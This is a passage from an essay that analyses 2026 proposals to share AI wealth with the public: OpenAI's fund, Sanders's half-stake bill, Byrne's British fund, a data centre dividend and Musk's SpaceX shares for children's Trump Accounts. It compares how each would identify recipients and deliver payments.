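Supporters also argue that payment respects consent, because a company that must buy data has to ask for it. This is true for a publisher that can refuse to sell, but a cheque sent years after a company copied someone's photographs doesn't give that person a choice, as Clearview's objectors complained. Paying people according to how much data they contributed can also make privacy worse. To pay each person accurately, Clearview would have had to link every face in its database to a name and a bank account.

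The incentive argument is stronger for future work than for data that companies already have. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* models a platform that shares revenue with some of its creators, and finds that this can encourage people to make more valuable content by hand, raise the platform's profit and leave better data for future models. But a promise of a few cents is too small to change what people do.

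Paying people equally avoids the valuation problem and can use the kind of list that let Taiwan pay 99% of eligible people. The objection that it pays people who contributed nothing is weak if most people's shares would be nearly equal anyway. A stronger objection is that models learn from writing all over the world, while a national dividend such as Talarico's would pay only Americans. A data levy could send part of its revenue abroad, but voters may be less willing to support that than a cheque for themselves.

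Licences and dividends can also be combined. Writers, publishers and photographers with identifiable work could sell licences, individually or through associations like those that helped authors claim money from Anthropic. Everyone else could receive an equal dividend without having to show what they had posted.

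## Public wealth funds and shares paid into personal accounts

An equal dividend needs a source of money every year. Several of the 2026 proposals would pay it from a public wealth fund. SpaceX and Elon Musk plan to put shares directly into children's accounts instead.

### OpenAI's fund and a gift of shares

OpenAI published its policy paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the paper's proposal for a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy. It would therefore lose less than a fund invested only in AI companies if the AI boom ended.

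"Stake" could mean a share that each citizen owns and can sell, or only a right to payments from shares that the state keeps. Some press reports called the stake automatic, which would mean people wouldn't have to apply, but the payer would still need a list of citizens, which the United States doesn't have. A Social Security number doesn't prove citizenship, because the government also issues numbers to immigrants with permission to work. Checking citizenship would turn away some citizens who lack the right papers.

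Sam Altman has also suggested that OpenAI and every other leading AI company give 5% of their stock to a fund that pays both the government and citizens, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post about a Financial Times report. For a company worth $1 trillion, 5% is $50 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, it would distribute $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each American before the government took its part. The post calls the proposal a bad bargain, arguing that the promised success is either hype or would do far more damage than 5% could repair.

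Fortune (2026) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put AI shares into Trump Accounts.

### Half the stock of the largest companies

Senator Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company.

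To give the fund half of its shares, a company has to double its share count. Suppose it has 100 million shares at $200 each, so it is worth $20 billion. It issues another 100 million to the fund. The company is still worth $20 billion, but each share is now worth $100, and the fund holds $10 billion. To keep the fund's stake at half, the company would have to match any shares it later issued, for example to pay staff, with an equal number for the fund.

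Sen. Bernie Sanders's office puts the value of his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% of that would give each of 342 million people about $1,020, which is consistent with the promised $1,000.

The payment would rise and fall with share prices, because the bill bases it on the average of the fund's month-end values. If that average were 13% lower, each person would get about $890.

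The fund would have difficulty raising $350 billion in cash. Under the U.S. Senate bill, no payment can require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from AI companies' dividends, and many fast-growing companies pay little or nothing. If the fund's companies paid dividends worth 1% of their share price, it would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. The commission running the fund might choose to sell shares to cover the rest. But selling 4% of its shares every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 33% in ten years, which would weaken the bill's other purpose of giving the public votes in these companies.

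Congress would also have to act again before anyone got paid, because the bill authorises spending from the fund but a separate law normally has to release the money. The commission would manage the investments and vote the shares, and it would have to publish how it voted at least every quarter. The bill does not require it to pay people or to count how many it reached.

Sources also differ on who would be eligible. The bill refers to "the American people" and Sanders's office to everyone in America, while Roll Call (2026) describes dividends to taxpayers. Paying only people who file tax returns would miss many of the poorest. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless a senator reintroduces it.

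In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska grew from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models on writing, art and code that belong to everyone. DeHaven also argues that a government that owns half of a company can't regulate it neutrally, and Sanders answers that public votes would let the government block harmful decisions. But the commission wouldn't be the only one with mixed motives, because everyone who received a dividend would lose money if a safety rule lowered AI share prices.

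### Byrne's fund and the data centre dividend

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain. He wants to expand the government's existing Sovereign AI Fund into a permanent one that takes a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a company create value. His first example is a faster grid connection, which is worth a lot to developers who have been told to wait until 2033. DeHaven's objection about resources applies less to Byrne's fund than to a tax on stock, because the public would give something in exchange for its stake.

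Byrne is responding to public distrust, citing a May poll by King's College London in which only 7% of the British public expected society to share the benefits of AI fairly. If the fund paid individuals, Britain's tax and benefit offices could supply much of the list of recipients. They did this for Child Trust Funds, though many of the children later lost track of the money.

President Trump's call for a data centre dividend responds to a similar problem, local opposition. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans oppose a new data centre in their community. In October Trump said financial deals had made unpopular projects popular, but he named no project. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) notes that he gave no amount, eligibility rules, funding method or timetable. Payments may not win residents over. Collins' *Trump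 says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* (2026) recalls an earlier offer of $10,000 that residents called a bribe.

Deciding who qualifies would be the main difficulty. Somebody would have to draw a boundary, and people just outside it may live with the same noise and power lines as those inside. Property records leave out tenants, and voter rolls leave out children and noncitizens. A credit on electricity bills would be easier to deliver because the power company already has the accounts, but it would pay households rather than individuals and would miss tenants whose landlord pays the bill.

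Local taxes avoid these problems. In Quincy, Washington, data centres provide more than half of the property-tax base, according to an advocate cited by Axios. Third Way, a US think tank, argues that tax from a data centre in Jay, a Maine town of about 4,600 people, could support schools, libraries and hospitals or reduce other property taxes.

### Dividend, share or public spending

These plans would give the public three different things, and each goes wrong in its own way.

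| | Cash dividend | Share a person can sell | Public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be on a list | Everyone eligible, updated every year | Everyone eligible on one date, then traceable for as long as they hold it | Nobody |
| What can go early | One year's cash | The whole stake | Whatever the legislature redirects |
| What a missed claim costs | One year's payment | The whole stake, until the owner finds it | Nothing, though people may not use the service |
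| People born later | Included | Left out, unless the fund keeps shares back | Included |

Dividing Sanders's $7 trillion in stock among 342 million people would give each about $20,500 in shares, which would pay the same $1,020 a year at a 5% dividend. Someone who missed a year's dividend would lose $1,020 and could try again the next year, whereas someone who never found their shares would lose the full $20,500. An owner short of cash might also sell cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers, and would give up about $8,200 by selling at 60% of the value.

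A single handout of shares also excludes people born after it. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so after a decade some 36 million people would have no stake unless they had inherited one. Heirs may not know the shares exist.

Shares are more secure than dividends because a legislature can cut a dividend whenever it needs the money. The Alaskan payments listed in Sanders's bill fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Taking back shares that people already own would be much harder, legally and politically.

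A fund can use an unclaimed dividend to raise the next payment, but an unclaimed share belongs to a particular person, so taking it back after a few years would be confiscating property. The fund would have to hold the share indefinitely and keep looking for the owner, or transfer it to a state's unclaimed property office.

A fund could combine the two approaches by giving each person a stake that pays a yearly dividend but can't be sold or inherited. It could then admit newborns and would lose only one payment at a time. But people couldn't use the capital to buy a house or leave it to their children.

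### One SpaceX share for every child

On 19 October 2026 Musk promised a SpaceX share to every American child. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) put the cost at roughly $10.8 billion, about 1% of Musk's holdings in the company. On 25 November Musk doubled the offer to two shares per child, one from SpaceX and one from himself. By then SpaceX's share price had fallen about 13% in a wider sell-off of AI-linked stocks, according to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026).

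SpaceX will spend no cash on its half. It will create up to 70 million new shares, which Lin estimates would dilute existing owners by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he bears nearly half of that dilution as well as the whole cost of his own gift.

SpaceX can't put shares directly into a child's account because retirement accounts of this kind accept contributions only in cash, according to Western CPE, which trains accountants. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) describes a route in which the donor transfers the stock to the Treasury, which contributes it to children's accounts as the donor instructs. Regulations in September set the terms for such gifts.

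Two separate locks apply. Musk agreed not to sell or give away his stock for 366 days after SpaceX went public in June 2026, so his matching share should arrive in June 2027. The children's lock lasts five years or until the account's growth period ends, whichever comes first. The Federal Register defines the growth period as ending on 31 December of the year in which the child turns 17. For a share that arrives in mid-December 2026, the rules give very different waits:

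| Year the child turns 17 | Time before the family can sell |
|---|---|
| 2026 | About two weeks |
| 2028 | About two years |
| 2031 or later | Five years |

The oldest children could sell almost at once, but they may miss Musk's share because their growth period ends six months before it arrives.

Some people who were children when Musk made the promise will get nothing. A child must be under 18 at the end of the year in which the account opens, so someone who turns 18 on 31 December 2026 is one day too old. Children without a Social Security number are also left out. A child who has a number but isn't a citizen can have an account, but the government's $1,000 is only for citizens.

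The value of SpaceX's gift depends on which accounts the company considers "currently active". By 8 December it had not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will count, according to *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* (Tronco, 2026). At $127.44 a share, the company's half is worth $8.9 billion if all 70 million accounts qualify and $1.3 billion if only 10 million do.

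Musk has urged parents to claim their children's accounts, and many have responded. Tronco reports that Brad Gerstner, an investor who campaigns for the accounts, counted 3 million claims in the week to 6 December, or about 430,000 a day, compared with 10,000 a day before the gift was in the news. Limiting the gift to claimed accounts would therefore prompt many families to claim. But it would also make an automatic gift opt-in, and evidence from the summer indicates that children in the poorest households would be the least likely to get it. SpaceX could instead give a share to every account now and let parents claim when they are ready.

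A New York Times report in May that officials might let billionaires donate shares to the accounts alarmed many readers, according to Huang and Roll (2026). One child might receive shares that soar, as Nvidia's did, and another might receive shares in a company that collapses, as the energy company Enron did in 2001. Trump Accounts otherwise prevent such unequal results by holding only funds that track broad indexes. The risk is modest while the gift is $255 on top of other money, but Musk says he will give another share every year, each of which would have its own five-year lock. Letting the Treasury sell donated stock and buy an index fund would protect the children better. Donors might like this less, since part of the appeal is that millions of families would own their company.

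Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and her husband are giving more than 2 million children one share each. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell*, reports that the gift is aimed at children aged 11 to 17, who were too old for Michael and Susan Dell's $250 gift.

### The five questions

In the table, the entries for Byrne's fund assume that it pays individuals from existing British records.

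| Proposal | Which list? | What must a person do? | How does it arrive? | Who keeps what nobody collects? | What is there to count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Citizens, though no register exists | Nothing, if the stake is automatic | Undecided | Undecided | Citizens with a stake |
| Altman's 5% gift | Citizens, though no register exists | Undecided | Dividends, shared with the government | Undecided | Citizens paid |
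| Sanders's bill | None named | Left to Congress | Direct payments and services | Left to Congress | Commission's votes; no count of people required |
| Byrne's fund | Tax, benefit and National Insurance records | Little, if the state has bank details | Bank transfer | The fund or the state | People eligible and paid |
| Data centre dividend | None; needs a boundary | Probably prove residence | Payments to the town, residents or both | The company, unless a deal says otherwise | Deals, then residents paid |
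| SpaceX gift | Accounts the Treasury has opened | Possibly claim the account | Through the Treasury into a locked account | The child, if the account qualifies; otherwise SpaceX never issues the share | Accounts with a share, and accounts claimed |

SpaceX's gift is the smallest of the national plans with a stated value, but its delivery is the most developed because the Treasury had already built the accounts. Sanders's plan is about 40 times as large in its first year as SpaceX's half of the gift, but it has no list of recipients or payment method.

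### Who should do the paying

The case for using the tax and benefit offices is that they already have records on most people. In 2020 the IRS reached about 92% of potentially eligible adults with the first pandemic payment. A yearly dividend could do better, because the payer would keep the bank details it collected and could use the time between payments to look for people it had missed. If finding each of the 18 million adults missed in 2020 cost $60, as each extra enrolment did in the Pennsylvania food assistance experiment, the total would be $1.1 billion, or 0.3% of one year's payout from Sanders's fund. The last few million would cost more to find, but even if the total were ten times as high, it would be about 3% of the payout.

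The objection is that these offices were set up for other work and would bring their existing rules and habits to this one. The IRS declined to pay 3.1 million people whose returns showed that they were owed money, because they hadn't claimed it. Immigrant families may fear that contact with one office will lead to trouble with another. People who owe tax or child support may expect the government to keep their payment. Congress could address many of these problems by ordering the IRS to pay without a claim, letting it use state benefit records to find people, and barring it from using the dividend to collect debts.

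A new agency's only job would be to deliver the payments. It could build a list of residents that didn't depend on who files a tax return, publish its delivery rate every year, and be held accountable for it. Alaska's dividend division works roughly like this and reports its applications and payments in detail. An agency separate from the fund's managers would also avoid the pressure to favour high share prices that a commission would face if it both voted the shares and sent the cheques.

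Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend Division handles about 670,000 applications a year, and a national agency would have about 500 times as many people to pay. If the agency started from an empty database, it would have to ask everyone to register, which would turn an automatic payment into an opt-in one. If it used the IRS's list, it would miss the people the IRS misses. It would also hold a new file on every resident, which thieves and future governments might want to use. A small office with the legal power to combine existing records and pay from them would keep most of the benefit of a national agency and avoid a mass registration.

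Spending the money on services needs no list of recipients, produces no uncashed cheques and gives fraudsters no payments to claim. It can also help people who have no documents or bank account. The $2.5 billion a year from a 5% stake in a trillion-dollar company would be only $7 a person, but it could pay for many clinics. The Texas fund mentioned in Sanders's bill gave schools nearly $5 billion for 2026–27, roughly $900 for each of the state's 5.5 million pupils. That is close to the $1,000 that Alaska paid each resident in 2025.

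If a wealth fund pays for schools, the legislature can cut its own school budget by the same amount, so that the windfall ends up paying for something else. Schools and clinics also reach only the people who use them, and those who live far from a good hospital gain little from a fund that improves it. Voters may not notice the money either, which matters to politicians who hope that a dividend will make AI more popular.

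In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders would start with direct payments and add health care, education and housing as the fund grows. That order works if the first payment really is about $1,000. If a fund starts with a few dollars a person, as one built on Altman's 5% would, it makes more sense to pay for services first and send money to individuals once each payment is large enough to be worth collecting.
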